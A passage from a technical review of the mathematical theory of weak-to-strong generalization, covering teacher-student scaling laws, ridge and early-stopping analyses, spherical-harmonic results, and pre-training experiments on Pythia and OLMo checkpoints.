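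Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out further differences between Oh and colleagues' setup and language models, including its convolutional architecture, its use of the whole dataset at every training step, and its lack of pre-training. In Awano and Suzuki's own model, pre-training has already given the student a small subspace that contains the target direction, but not the direction itself. If the subspace has s dimensions, the student can find the direction from roughly s^(3/2) of the teacher's outputs, regardless of the input dimension. Oh and colleagues' student can learn without pre-training because each of its random filters already leans towards one sign of the hard signal and can start growing at once. For some other targets, a randomly initialised network has almost no gradient to follow.

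## Finite data and scaling laws (2025 to September 2026)

With finite data, the errors of student and teacher depend on the number of labels. In large models, the error with n labels is often roughly C·n^(−γ) for constants C and γ, a relationship called a scaling law. A student could have a smaller C than its teacher with the same γ, which would reduce the error by the same percentage at every n. Or it could have a larger γ, and then its relative advantage would grow without limit as n increases. For example, if the teacher's error falls like n^(−1/2) and the student's like n^(−2/3), a million times more data divides the teacher's error by 1,000 and the student's by 10,000.

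The theories in this area assume that both the kernel eigenvalues and the target's coefficients follow power laws:

ψ_k = k^(−α)  and  a_k² = k^(−(1+2αr))

with α > 1 and r > 0. The larger r is, the more of the target lies in the strongest directions. A convenient case is α = 2 and r = 1/2, where ψ_k = 1/k² and a_k² = 1/k³.

### A negative result for ridgeless students

Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, studied linear students that fit their labels by minimum-norm interpolation and have fewer labels than dimensions. They mainly compared the student with the same student trained on equally many true labels, not with its teacher. They also worked out which of all linear functions would be the best teacher for the student.

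An interpolating student misses a share s_k = ν/(ψ_k + ν) of its teacher's coefficient in direction k. The number ν is such that the learned shares, 1 − s_k, add up to the number of labels n_S. The best teacher compensates for this in advance by multiplying each of the target's coefficients by

1 / [(1 − s_k) + (Ω/(1 − Ω)) · s_k²/(1 − s_k)],  where Ω = (1/n_S) Σ_k (1 − s_k)²

For α = 2 and many labels, Ω is about 1/2. In a direction where the student learns 71% of the coefficient in the labels, the best teacher overstates the true coefficient by 21%, and the student ends up with 85% of it. Where the student learns only 25%, the best teacher reduces the coefficient to 40% of its true value, because the student can use little of the signal in that direction and the rest disturbs its other estimates as label noise would.

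A teacher that can only keep or drop each feature should drop the weak ones, keeping roughly the n_S strongest when α = 2. This teacher has fewer features than its student, yet the student learns better from its labels than from true labels. The advantage disappears if all eigenvalues are equal or if the student has more labels than dimensions.

But even the best teacher does not change the exponent. With true labels or with ideal ones, the student's error falls as

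n_S^(−2α·min(r,1))

as long as the label noise also shrinks at least this fast. For α = 2, r = 1/2 and no noise, the formulas imply that the best teacher multiplies the error by π/4, or about 0.79, at every large n_S. About 13% more true labels would have the same effect.

This result limits how much better a teacher's labels can be than true labels for training a student. It doesn't settle whether a student's error can fall faster than its teacher's, because a teacher may learn so poorly from true labels that its error falls slowly or not at all. An experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, illustrates the difference between the two comparisons. Ildiz and colleagues trained a pre-trained ResNet-50 on the labels of three small convolutional networks. This student outperformed each of its teachers, but not a ResNet-50 trained on true labels.

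### How many directions each model resolves

Wu and colleagues (ICML 2026) directly compared the rates of student and teacher. Both models are random feature networks trained by ridge regression on finite samples. The teacher has M_T units and is trained on n_T true labels with noise of variance σ². The student has M_S units and is trained on n_S labels from the teacher. The loss sums the squared errors rather than averaging them, so the ridge penalties λ_T and λ_S must be divided by n_T and n_S to match the penalty in the earlier sections. All these sizes and penalties are powers of n_T.

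Each model can resolve only a limited number of directions:

D_T = min{(n_T/λ_T)^(1/α), n_T, M_T} = n_T^(z_T)

D_S = min{(n_S/λ_S)^(1/α), n_S, M_S} = n_T^(z_S)

The first entry in each list comes from the penalty, which suppresses direction k once its eigenvalue k^(−α) falls below λ/n. The other two entries apply because a model cannot resolve more directions than it has examples or units. The exponents z_T and z_S measure the two models' effective resolution.

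If the teacher is wide enough, its error is, apart from constant factors,

L_T ≈ σ² · n_T^(z_T − 1) + n_T^(−2αR·z_T),  where R = min(r, 1)

The first term is variance, since each resolved direction adds noise of about σ²/n_T. The second is squared bias, which comes mainly from the parts of the target that the teacher does not resolve. R cannot exceed 1 because a ridge penalty shrinks even the strongest directions slightly, and for very smooth targets this shrinkage causes most of the bias. A finer resolution increases the variance and reduces the bias. The best compromise is z_T = 1/(1 + 2αR), which makes the error fall with exponent 2αR/(1 + 2αR). For r up to 1, this is the minimax rate, the fastest that any method can guarantee for all targets of this kind.

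The student's error is at least of the same form, with the smaller of z_T and z_S in place of z_T. A student with a finer resolution than its teacher copies all the teacher's noise and cannot recover what the teacher has missed. Its error can therefore fall faster than the teacher's only if

z_T > z_S

so the student must resolve fewer directions than its teacher, even if it has many more units.

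For the same reason, no student can improve on the rate of a teacher whose width and penalty are both optimally tuned. Choosing the student's resolution involves the same trade-off between variance and bias as tuning the teacher, so it cannot give a better exponent than the teacher's best choice.

### Removing variance from an overfitted teacher

When a teacher's resolution is too fine, most of its error is variance. Wu and colleagues prove that a suitable student can then always achieve a faster rate.

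For α = 2 and r = 1/2, the best resolution is z_T = 1/3. If the teacher instead has at least n_T units and almost no penalty, then z_T = 1 and it fits noise in about n_T directions, each adding about σ²/n_T to its error. The total is of order σ² however large n_T becomes, so more data does not help this teacher.

Its student has n_S = n_T labels, a penalty of λ_S = n_T^(1/3) and at least n_T^(1/3) units. The penalty limits it to

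D_S = (n_T/n_T^(1/3))^(1/2) = n_T^(1/3)

directions, so z_S = 1/3. The noise it inherits from these directions is of order n_T^(1/3)/n_T = n_T^(−2/3). The part of the target that it misses is of the same order, because the sum of 1/k³ beyond direction D_S is about 1/(2D_S²). The student's error therefore falls at the minimax rate of n_T^(−2/3), while its teacher's does not fall at all.

The table gives approximate errors calculated from the paper's formulas for very wide networks, with σ² = 1 and no penalty on the teacher. A model that always predicts zero would have an error of 1.2.

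| True labels n_T | Teacher without a penalty | Its student | Teacher with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.00028 | 0.00013 |

The student's error is about 2.2 times that of a well-tuned teacher, but both errors fall at the same rate. The quadratic lower bound of Medvedev and colleagues does not rule out such students, because this overfitted teacher is not shrinkage-optimal.

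The student also needs enough labels, because the teacher's noise in directions the student does not resolve acts as label noise, which averages out only if n_S is much larger than D_S. To reach the best rate, the student needs at least about n_T^(z_T) labels, which is n_T in this example. With only n_T^(2/3) labels and the same resolution, its error would fall as n_T^(−1/3).

The student in this example does not need to be larger than its teacher, and with n_T^(1/3) units it would be much narrower. If the student has unlimited labels and its penalty does not grow with the number of labels, only its width can limit its resolution, so it must be narrower than the teacher to outperform it.

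### Removing bias from a narrow teacher

A student can also have a faster rate when most of its teacher's error is bias, but then it does need more units than the teacher, and r must exceed 1/2. The part of the bias that the student removes comes from the teacher having too few random units to fully separate strong directions from weak ones. These errors spread over many directions, so a student with a coarser resolution can filter them out, much as it filters noise. The student can therefore have a faster rate even when the teacher is trained on clean labels.

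Suppose α = 2 and r = 1, and the teacher has n_T^0.3 units and a penalty small enough that only its width limits its resolution. Its mixing error is of order 1/(D_T·M_T) = n_T^(−0.6), which is larger than its other errors, and no other penalty would give a faster rate at this width. A student with n_T units, n_T labels and a penalty of n_T^0.6 resolves n_T^0.2 directions, and its error falls like n_T^(−0.8). For n_T = 100,000, the teacher has about 32 units and an error of order 0.001, while the student resolves about 10 directions and has an error of order 0.0001.

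The student's exponent of 0.8 is the best a teacher of any width could reach. The narrow teacher is well tuned for its size, so the student gains by making up for the teacher's lack of units rather than for a poor choice of penalty. This type of gain requires both a limited teacher width and a limited number of teacher labels. If both networks are infinitely wide, or if the student has unlimited labels, only variance reduction can improve the rate.

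### Tests of the formulas and a gap in the proof

Wu and colleagues derived the rates from a deterministic equivalent for the student's error. They tested this formula on MNIST images and on artificial data with a non-linear target. Teacher and student had the same width and number of labels, and the teacher's penalty was half the student's. Over ten runs per setting, the measured errors followed the formula closely as width, sample size and penalty varied. The experiments did not measure scaling exponents.

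To examine the exponents, the researchers simulated Gaussian features with power-law eigenvalues in 20,000 dimensions and averaged the results over 25 runs. In the first setting, the teacher's error did not fall with more data, while a well-tuned student reached the minimax rate. In the second, the teacher learned from noiseless labels and its error was mostly bias, and two of three students improved on its rate. In the third, the teacher was optimally tuned and no student improved on its rate.

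The proof is weaker than these results suggest. It bounds the absolute difference between the student's actual error and the formula, and this bound shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the smallest width or sample size. For α = 2 and r = 1/2, the predicted error of n_T^(−2/3) is smaller than the bound, so the theorem does not guarantee that rate. The researchers conjecture that the relative difference is also small, which others had already proved for the teacher. Their theorem does cover cases with slower rates, where α is close to 1 and r is close to 0, including some in which the teacher's error never falls and the student is minimax optimal.

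### A faster rate through early stopping

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (June 2026) studies early stopping, which the ridge analysis does not cover. It considers linear regression trained with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. Each model uses every example only once, so the number of labels the student receives also sets its training time.

The paper's main theorem bounds the student's error with three terms. The first is the teacher's error, which the student inherits fully in the directions it has learned and only slightly in the others. The second comes from the student's limited training. The third is the part of the target that the student could express but its teacher could not, plus the part the student has not yet learned.

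The rates assume that both models can express the target and that it lies entirely in the k strongest directions. If the eigenvalues of both models fall like j^(−α) in direction j, and the student has learned D_S directions, its error is at most of order

D_S/n_T + (k/D_S)^(2α) · n_T^(−(1 − 1/α))

apart from logarithms. The first term is the noise inherited in the learned directions, and it grows as training continues. The second is the teacher's total noise, multiplied by a factor that represents the small share reaching the student from directions it has not learned. For α = 2 and a fixed k, the sum is smallest when D_S is about n_T^0.1. The student's error is then of order n_T^(−0.9), compared with n_T^(−0.5) for the teacher's bound. The student gains this exponent of 0.4 with exactly the same features as its teacher.

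As in the ridge analysis, the teacher's resolution is too fine for the task. It has learned roughly n_T^(1/2) directions, but the target lies in only k of them. The paper's bound for training on true labels implies that a teacher with smaller learning steps could reach an error of order 1/n_T, up to logarithmic factors, which is better than the student's rate.

The paper also proposes that students gain more, whatever their size, when the target lies in few of their leading directions. The researchers tested this on several pre-trained vision models, with AlexNet as the teacher. Students that needed fewer feature dimensions to keep 90% of their performance had a higher PGR. This supports the idea for pre-trained features, but it does not show that a randomly initialised network would concentrate a task in the same way.

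### Too few labels to copy the teacher

In September 2026, Zeinalpour and Najafi asked whether a shortage of teacher labels can by itself have the same effect as deliberate restraints like penalties and early stopping. Their teacher and student are linear models with the same d features, and both use minimum-norm interpolation. The kth eigenvalue is k^(−α), and the target's weight vector is random, with the same expected square in every coordinate. The teacher is trained on fewer than d true labels.

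If the student has at least d labels, it copies the teacher exactly. With fewer, it keeps only the part of the teacher's weight vector that lies in the n_S dimensions its inputs span. On average, it keeps a larger share of the weights in high-variance directions than in low-variance ones. The expected shares add up to n_S, and none is zero or one. The student therefore always loses some of the target and some of the teacher's error, and it outperforms the teacher only if it loses enough of the error.

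The outcome depends on whether α is below or above 2, and the formula of Ildiz and colleagues helps explain why. Let V_T be the variance part of the teacher's error. Most of it lies in directions that a student with few labels cannot resolve, so it acts as label noise. An interpolating student turns label noise of variance V into an error of V·Ω/(1 − Ω), and Ω/(1 − Ω) approaches α − 1 as the number of labels grows. The student's error from this source is therefore about (α − 1)·V_T, which is 20% less than V_T for α = 1.8 and 20% more for α = 2.2.

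For α below 2, the student gains once the reduction in variance outweighs the part of the target it has lost, which is about c_α · n_S^(−(α−1)). When the label noise is small, this gives the threshold that Zeinalpour and Najafi derive:

n_S > [c_α/((2 − α) · V_T)]^(1/(α−1)),  where c_α = [(π/α)/sin(π/α)]^α

For α = 1.8 and V_T = 0.1, the student needs about 480 labels to outperform its teacher, regardless of the dimension. A more accurate teacher has a smaller V_T, so its student needs more labels.

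The full results, which assume that n_T grows in proportion to d, are:

- For α up to 2, the student outperforms its teacher at every fixed ratio n_S/d between 0 and 1, if d is large enough.
- For α between 2 and 1 + √2 (about 2.41), it does so only if n_S/d is above a critical value that depends on α, the noise and n_T/d.
- For α between 2 and 1 + √2 and small label noise, no fixed number of labels is enough as d grows.

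Zeinalpour and Najafi compared these predictions with simulations for d = 400 and n_T = 200, with 1,000 runs per setting. The table gives the numbers of teacher labels below 400 at which the student outperformed its teacher.

| α | Noise variance σ² | Predicted | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 16 or more | 18 or more |
| 1.8 | 2 | any number | any number |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 34 or more | 39 or more |
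| 2.2 | 2 | 1 to 3, and 29 or more | 1 or 2, and 30 or more |

In the last row, the favourable numbers form two separate intervals. The lower interval is less remarkable because the teacher is worse than always predicting zero. Its error is about 4.1 by the standard formula for ridgeless regression, compared with about 1.5 for the zero predictor. A student with one or two labels can therefore outperform this teacher despite having learned very little. The teacher in the second row is also worse than the zero predictor. At the lower noise level, both teachers are better than the zero predictor, so their students' gains are more meaningful.

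In every setting, the gain disappears as n_S approaches d, a decline that researchers have also seen when training language models on other models' outputs. A shortage of labels therefore regularises the student, but it is a weak substitute for a penalty. With α = 1.8 and a number of labels well above the threshold but far below d, the student removes only about a fifth of its teacher's variance. The theorem of Wu and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion for rates. A very wide student with almost no penalty resolves as many directions as it has labels, so the teacher's unresolved noise does not average out, and the student's variance falls no faster than the teacher's. (In their discussion, they state that such a student can improve the rate for a range of sample sizes, but this conflicts with the theorem, which requires n_S to grow faster than D_S.)

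### A wider student with limited labels

Zeinalpour and Najafi also studied students with more units than their teachers, using the linear random feature networks of Medvedev and colleagues. As before, the target depends only on the k strong coordinates of the d-dimensional input, and the teacher errs only because it has too few units. The student trains to convergence without a penalty, and both its width and its number of labels can now limit its accuracy.

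If n_S and M_S are both above d, the student copies its teacher. If either is below k, it does worse. Between these extremes, the result depends on which of the two is smaller. Suppose the teacher has fewer units than there are strong coordinates, and the student has more than k but fewer than d. If the student has fewer labels than units, it gains only when n_S lies between

[A − √(A² − 16k·M_S)]/4  and  [A + √(A² − 16k·M_S)]/4,  where A = M_S + M_T + 2k

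and n_S must also lie between k and M_S. If it has more labels than units, it gains when M_S + M_T > 2k and

n_S > 2M_S(M_S − k)/(M_S + M_T − 2k)

One of their simulations had d = 400, k = 20, a teacher with 16 units and a student with 320. According to these formulas, the student outperforms its teacher with 45 to 143 labels and again with 649 or more. Between those ranges, the student's error peaks sharply at 320 labels, where the number of labels equals its number of units and least squares is least stable. If the number of labels is fixed at 200 and the student's size varies, it outperforms its teacher with 26 to 94 units or with more than 430. Over 200 runs, the measured gains followed the theory closely except near the peak.

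Zeinalpour and Najafi call this the active-bottleneck principle. The scarcer of the two resources determines how much of the teacher's error the student filters out, so it must be neither too small nor too large. The other resource only reduces estimation noise, and more of it always helps. In this model the student can outperform its teacher only if it has more units, whereas with identical linear models a shortage of labels was enough.

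The theorem determines whether there is a gain, but the gain may be very small. The student can filter out only the teacher's error in the weak coordinates, which is of order 1/d when k, M_T and d grow in proportion. The gain therefore tends to zero as d grows.

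## Exact gains and the choice of stopping time (October 2026)

For ReLU networks with early stopping, Medvedev and colleagues had proved an exponent of 1.49. Their simulations suggested about 1.85, and no student's exponent could exceed 2. In October 2026, Oliveira and Paquette showed that the exponent is 2 if the target is a single spherical harmonic and Gaussian universality holds. Their formulas also give the student's error at other stopping times and for targets that combine several harmonics, where the gain can be smaller or disappear.

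The setup is the same as before, with an infinitely wide student and inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions.

### Degree as a measure of complexity

Spherical harmonics are the sphere's equivalent of sines and cosines on a circle, with degree in place of frequency. Apart from scaling, x_1 is a harmonic of degree one, and x_1·x_2 and x_1² − 1/d are harmonics of degree two. Harmonics of the same degree share a kernel eigenvalue.

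Higher degrees are harder for both models. The student takes a time of about d^(k+1) to learn degree k. A narrow teacher has difficulty because higher degrees have more harmonics, with about d^k/k! at degree k. In 32 dimensions, there are 32 harmonics of degree one, 527 of degree two and 51,832 of degree four.

Oliveira and Paquette write the teacher's width as M_T = d^α. A teacher of this width can fit roughly d^α directions, which is enough for the harmonics of degrees below α but not for those above. In 32 dimensions, a teacher with 10,000 units has α = 2.66, so it can learn a quadratic target but not an arbitrary target of degree four.

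### The teacher's error

The results concern the deterministic equivalents, in which the teacher misses a share s_j = ν/(ψ_j + ν) of the target's coefficient a_j in direction j. The number ν is the one for which the learned shares add up to the number of units:

Σ_j (1 − s_j) = M_T

For a ReLU teacher with d^α units, ν is of order d^(−α−1). The teacher therefore misses a share of order d^(−(α−k)) at each degree k below α and almost everything at degrees above α.

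Its error is L_T = Σ_j a_j² s_j, which splits into two parts:

L_T = Σ_j a_j² s_j² + Σ_j a_j² s_j(1 − s_j)

The first sum is the squared bias, and the second is the variance over the random draw of the teacher's units. If the target is a single harmonic, s_j has one value s for the whole target, so L_T = s and the squared bias is L_T², as in the earlier two-direction example. Variance makes up a larger share of the error when the teacher is more accurate, so early stopping can remove a larger share of it.

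### Bias falls while variance rises

The student's error at time t is the sum of a squared bias B(t) and a variance V(t):

B(t) = Σ_j a_j² (s_j + (1 − s_j)·exp(−ψ_j t))²

V(t) = H(t) · Σ_j a_j² s_j(1 − s_j)

In the squared bias, s_j is the share of the target that the teacher has missed, and the exponential term is the share that the student has not yet learned from the teacher. H(t), the fraction of the teacher's variance that the student has copied, is the average of (1 − exp(−ψ_j t))² over all directions, weighted in proportion to s_j(1 − s_j).

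As the exponentials shrink, the squared bias falls from 1 and the variance rises from 0. At infinite time, H is 1, and the two parts are the two sums that make up L_T.

Early stopping works well here because the weights in H(t) lie mostly at high degrees. Each degree k below α accounts for a fraction of about d^(−2(α−k)) of the teacher's variance, and nearly all of the variance lies near or above degree α. The student can therefore learn a low-degree target long before it copies much of the variance.

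For a target of degree k_0, the theorem uses the stopping time

T = (log M_T + log(1/L_T))/ψ

where ψ is the eigenvalue at degree k_0. At this time the student has still to learn a share L_T/M_T of the teacher's coefficient on the target, which is negligible compared with the share L_T that the teacher missed. The squared bias is therefore almost exactly L_T². If α is greater than k_0, the variance is smaller still, and

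L_S is of order L_T²

This matches the lower bound, so no other stopping time could give a better exponent.

Oliveira and Paquette prove the result for any non-polynomial activation function, not only ReLU, provided that the network can represent the target's degree. A tanh network cannot represent even harmonics, because its kernel contains only odd degrees. The teacher's best fit to an even harmonic is therefore zero, so the student learns nothing and both errors stay at 1.

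### Comparison with the earlier bound and with simulations

The new result also applies to much narrower teachers. The bound of Medvedev and colleagues shows a gain only when the teacher has more than about d^(2k_0) units, while the deterministic equivalent shows one above about d^(k_0). For a quadratic target in 32 dimensions, this lowers the requirement from about a million units to about a thousand, ignoring constants. With d^5 units and a quadratic target, the older bound gives an exponent of 4/3 instead of 2.

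The older bound still covers cases that the new one does not. It holds for actual random networks without assuming universality, and it applies when the dimension stays fixed as the teacher's width grows. Oliveira and Paquette instead let the dimension and the teacher's width grow together.

The new theory may also explain why the earlier simulations gave an exponent below 2. Their target was linear, and the narrowest teacher had 16 units in 32 dimensions, too few to represent every linear function, so the quadratic rate should not apply to that teacher.

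Oliveira and Paquette tested their formulas in d = 8, 16 and 28 dimensions, with a target of degree two and teachers of d³ units. They drew each teacher at random but calculated the infinitely wide student's error directly, without training a finite network. At the theorem's stopping time, the predicted student error was 15%, 4% and 1% below the simulated average, respectively. In 28 dimensions, where the teacher had 21,952 units, the student's error was 1.067 times the square of the teacher's, against a predicted 1.066. The predicted errors there were about 0.002 for the teacher and 0.000004 for the student.

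### Stopping too early or too late

To study other stopping times, Oliveira and Paquette replace the target's degree in the formula for T with a stopping degree γ. The student then trains for a time of order d^(γ+1)·log d, long enough to learn the teacher's components up to degree γ but not those of the next degree.

For a target that is a single harmonic of degree k_0, the outcome depends on α, k_0 and γ:

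- If α ≤ k_0, the teacher cannot learn the target. Both errors stay of order 1, whatever the stopping time.
- If α > k_0 but γ < k_0, the student stops before it has learned the target, so its error is of order 1 even if the teacher is accurate.
- If γ lies between k_0 and the midpoint (α + k_0)/2, the student's error is of order L_T².
- If γ lies between the midpoint and α, the student's error is of order L_T^ρ, where ρ = (3α − k_0 − 2γ)/(α − k_0) is between 1 and 2.
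- If γ ≥ α, the student has copied most of the teacher's variance, and its error is of the same order as the teacher's.

The student's squared bias and variance are equal at the midpoint, γ = (α + k_0)/2, and the variance is larger beyond it. Once the student has learned the target, its squared bias stays at about d^(−2(α−k_0)). Its variance is the teacher's variance, about d^(−(α−k_0)), multiplied by the fraction the student has copied, about d^(−2(α−γ)).

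Suppose α = 5 and k_0 = 2, so the teacher's error is of order d^(−3) and the midpoint is 3.5. The table gives the order of each quantity, without constants and logarithms. ReLU networks have no harmonics of degree three or five, so the table has no stops at those degrees.

| Stopping degree γ | Squared bias | Variance | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | d^(−11) | 1 |
| 2 | d^(−6) | d^(−9) | d^(−6) = L_T² |
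| 4 | d^(−6) | d^(−5) | d^(−5) = L_T^(5/3) |
| 6 | d^(−6) | d^(−3) | d^(−3) = L_T |

Stopping at degree four means training about d² times longer than necessary. The extra training does not reduce the student's squared bias, and the student copies the teacher's errors in the degree-four harmonics. The exponent drops from 2 to 5/3, although the student is still far more accurate than its teacher.

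Training for too long does less harm than stopping too soon. In this example, the variance stays below the squared bias until the student has trained for about d^1.5 times as long as it needs to learn the target, which is a factor of 1,000 in 100 dimensions. If the student stops at a tenth of the theorem's time, it has not yet learned a share d^(−0.8) of the target, and its error is of order d^(−1.6), much larger than the teacher's d^(−3).

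### Targets with several degrees

A target that combines several degrees has no single natural stopping time, because the student learns each degree at a different speed. For any such target, a gain is still certain if the teacher is wide enough to learn the highest degree in the target, k_0, and the student stops at a degree that is at least k_0 but less than α. The ratio of the student's error to the teacher's then falls as a power of d.

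Oliveira and Paquette state that this ratio is at most d^(−(α−k_0)) throughout that range. This conflicts with their result for single harmonics, where the ratio past the midpoint is d^(−2(α−γ)), which is larger. The conflict does not affect the conclusion that every mixture shows a gain, because both expressions tend to zero.

If the student stops before it has learned the highest degrees, its error includes the part of the target it has not learned. It can then improve on the teacher by a power of d only if that part is much smaller than the teacher's total error.

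Two examples show how a mixture can limit the gain. Both use the target

f = √(1 − w)·Y_2 + √w·Y_4

where Y_2 and Y_4 are harmonics of degrees two and four, and w is the small share of the target's mean square that has degree four.

**A component the teacher cannot learn.** In the first example, the teacher has d³ units and w = c/d for a constant c. The teacher learns the quadratic part with an error of about 0.07/d, but it misses almost all of the degree-four part, which adds about c/d to the error. The total error tends to zero as d grows, but only because the degree-four part becomes a smaller share of the target.

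Stopping at degree two removes nearly all of the student's error in the quadratic part. The degree-four part is missing from the teacher's labels, so the student cannot learn it at any stopping time, and the student's error is at least about c/d. For c = 0.07, the best student has half the teacher's error, however large d becomes. For c = 1, the best student's error is only about 7% lower than the teacher's.

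A small teacher error therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain. Two teachers with equally large errors can produce very different students, depending on whether the error is mostly variance or mostly a missing part of the target.

**Two components that need different stopping times.** In the second example, the teacher has d^5 units and w is of order d^(−5). The teacher can now learn both parts, and each on its own would allow a quadratic gain. The teacher's error is of order d^(−3) and comes almost entirely from the quadratic part, so a quadratic gain for the mixture would reduce the student's error to order d^(−6).

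If the student stops soon after learning the quadratic part, it misses the degree-four part, and its error is about w, which is of order d^(−5). If it trains long enough to learn the degree-four part, it also copies the teacher's degree-four errors. The teacher makes these errors while fitting the much larger quadratic part, and their total size, A, is also of order d^(−5).

Let y = exp(−ψt), where ψ is the eigenvalue at degree four. This is the share of the degree-four components that the student has not yet learned. Its error is then at least

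w·y² + A·(1 − y)²

The first term is the missing signal and the second is the copied error. No value of y makes both small, and the minimum of their sum is wA/(w + A). For w = A, the best student stops when it has learned half of the degree-four components, and the sum equals w/2. The student's error is therefore of order d^(−5) at best, which is of order L_T^(5/3). The exponent 5/3 is the same as for a purely quadratic target when the student stops at degree four.

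The student still improves on its teacher by a factor of order d², so its PGR approaches 100% as d grows. It falls short of a quadratic gain only in high dimensions. For the values of w that Oliveira and Paquette plot, the best student's error is about d/48 times the square of the teacher's, or about 21 times the square in 1,000 dimensions.

Early stopping can remove the variance that a teacher's random units introduce, but the two examples show limits with different causes. In the first, the teacher could not represent part of the target, so its labels contain no information about that part for the student to recover. In the second, the labels contain the information, but early stopping cannot separate it from errors of the same degree.

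### Remaining assumptions

The theorems describe the deterministic equivalents. Applying them to real random feature networks requires assuming that the ratio between each network's actual error and the formula tends to 1 as the dimension d grows. A small absolute difference would not be enough, because the errors can be as small as d^(−6). As in Wu and colleagues' ridge analysis, this relative accuracy is not proved for the student's stage.

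The simulations support the assumption only for a quadratic target and teachers with d³ units. The results for mixed targets were calculated from the formulas and not checked against randomly drawn teachers.

The student is also infinitely wide. A finite student would add random errors from its own units. Oliveira and Paquette expect the results to hold for a wide enough student, but they do not calculate the width needed.

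Choosing the stopping time still requires some knowledge of the target. The formula for T includes the teacher's error, but a rough guess is enough because only its logarithm matters. The target's degree matters far more. Mistaking a quadratic target for one of degree four makes training about d² times too long, and the opposite mistake stops training before the student has learned the target.

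## What the proofs establish for large language models (2025 to late 2026)

The proofs show that a student can outperform its teacher without pre-training, but language models might still outperform theirs mainly because of what they learned in pre-training. Yao and colleagues argued for this explanation in detail in May 2026.

### A target that a random start cannot find

In Yao and colleagues' model, the student has to find a single hidden direction. The difficulty depends on the target's information exponent. If z is the input's coordinate along that direction, the exponent is the lowest degree of a polynomial in z that correlates with the target. The target 2z has exponent 1, while z³ − 3z has exponent 3 because, for Gaussian z, it is uncorrelated with both z and z².

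A random starting direction has an overlap of about 1/√d with the hidden one, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. For a target with exponent k, the average pull towards the hidden direction is proportional to the overlap raised to the power k − 1. With exponent 3 this factor is 0.0001, and random variation between examples outweighs the pull, so a number of true labels proportional to d is not enough. Yao and colleagues assume that the teacher's overlap with the hidden direction does not shrink as d grows, so the student remains worse than its teacher.

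The model represents pre-training as a better starting point. The inputs vary most along one direction, which is close to the hidden target direction. Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variance, so it can bring the student near the target without labels. The teacher's labels then determine which way the student should point along that direction, and gradient descent starts from there. In simulations, this helped only if the extra variance was large enough to detect and its direction was relevant to the task.

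Let w be the student's direction and w* the target's. Near the target, the average gradient g of the student's training loss satisfies

⟨g, w − w*⟩ ≥ μ‖w − w*‖² − φ‖w − w*‖

where μ measures the curvature of the loss and φ limits the error that the teacher's labels introduce into the gradient. The right-hand side is positive while the student is further than φ/μ from the target, so gradient descent on average moves it closer. For three activation functions, the proof guarantees this only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the target. In simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees.

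The main theorem shows that a student starting in this region stays there, but not that the teacher's labels cause it to outperform the teacher. If the student's direction equals the teacher's, its training loss and g are both zero, so by the inequality a teacher inside the region must be within φ/μ of the target. The theorem's bound on the student's squared distance never falls below 2φ²/μ², which is at least twice the teacher's squared distance, so it cannot guarantee an improvement. If the teacher is outside the region, the student ends up closer to the target than the teacher, but it was already closer before gradient descent began.

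The simulations are better evidence of a real gain. The teacher's overlap with the target was 0.5. With a suitable learning rate, a student whose pre-training direction had an overlap of 0.4 started with a larger error than its teacher and finished with a smaller one. This can happen because the two models' errors partly cancel. If their errors point in unrelated directions, the direction halfway between student and teacher has an overlap of 0.58 with the target, higher than either model's. In longer runs, the errors of successful students slowly rose back towards the teacher's.

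None of this contradicts the proofs for students without pre-training, which use targets that the student can learn. The proofs by Medvedev and colleagues and by Oliveira and Paquette also give the student unlimited labels. According to Awano and Suzuki, gradient descent that uses each example once needs about d^(k−1) labels in d dimensions when the exponent k is above 2. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, this is a million labels rather than a few thousand. The teacher must have had a similar advantage, because a teacher that started at random with only a few thousand labels would also have failed.

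In an appendix, Yao and colleagues accept that the effect is "theoretically possible through architectural capacity alone", so their stated view is only that "pre-training is necessary in the context of LLMs".

### Tests on partly trained language models

To support this narrower claim, Yao and colleagues tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points during pre-training. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two openly available language models with about seven billion parameters each. The teachers came from the same model families and had about one billion parameters.

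One task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had marked as more helpful (HH-RLHF), and the other was to predict which reply was more harmless (CAI-Harmless). The teacher labelled 4,000 examples for each task. The researchers froze the student and trained a linear output layer on those labels in one pass.

Students built on early checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 from Pythia, did not outperform their teachers. With more pre-training, the students' accuracy rose above their teachers' and then levelled off with some fluctuation. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on each checkpoint's last-layer activations, using true labels. Over the first 50 checkpoints, its accuracy rose and fell with the student's. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation and R², the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for.

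| Model | Dataset | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | CAI-Harmless | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-6.9B | HH-RLHF | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| OLMo-7B | CAI-Harmless | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| OLMo-7B | HH-RLHF | 0.44 | 0.66 |

This classifier predicted the student's accuracy better than the checkpoint's ordinary pre-training loss did.

The early failures may have occurred because a model with seven billion parameters that has barely begun pre-training is weaker than a pre-trained model with one billion. If the student would do worse than the teacher even when trained on true labels, its failure does not show that strong students need pre-training, because it is not a strong student. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing each checkpoint's gain with its own ceiling, which is its performance when trained on true labels. Yao and colleagues trained ceiling models, but their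 main results compare the student only with a fixed teacher.

The high correlation (R² = 0.90) is also partly expected, because the student is a linear classifier on frozen features. The two accuracies therefore come from similar models that differ mainly in the labels they were trained on, and both should improve when the features improve.

An untrained transformer with a trainable linear output layer is a kind of random feature model, so the earliest checkpoints resemble the students in the random feature proofs. But in those proofs the teacher is a narrower model that also has random features, whereas Yao and colleagues used pre-trained teachers. A direct test of the random feature mechanism in language models would have to start both teacher and student from random initialisation.

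The experiments support the conclusion that pre-training is a large part of what makes the bigger model stronger in existing language models, and that a student without pre-training does not outperform a pre-trained teacher. The evidence covers only reward modelling with fairly small models. Yao and colleagues name mathematical reasoning and programming as areas still to test.

### Students that already know part of the task

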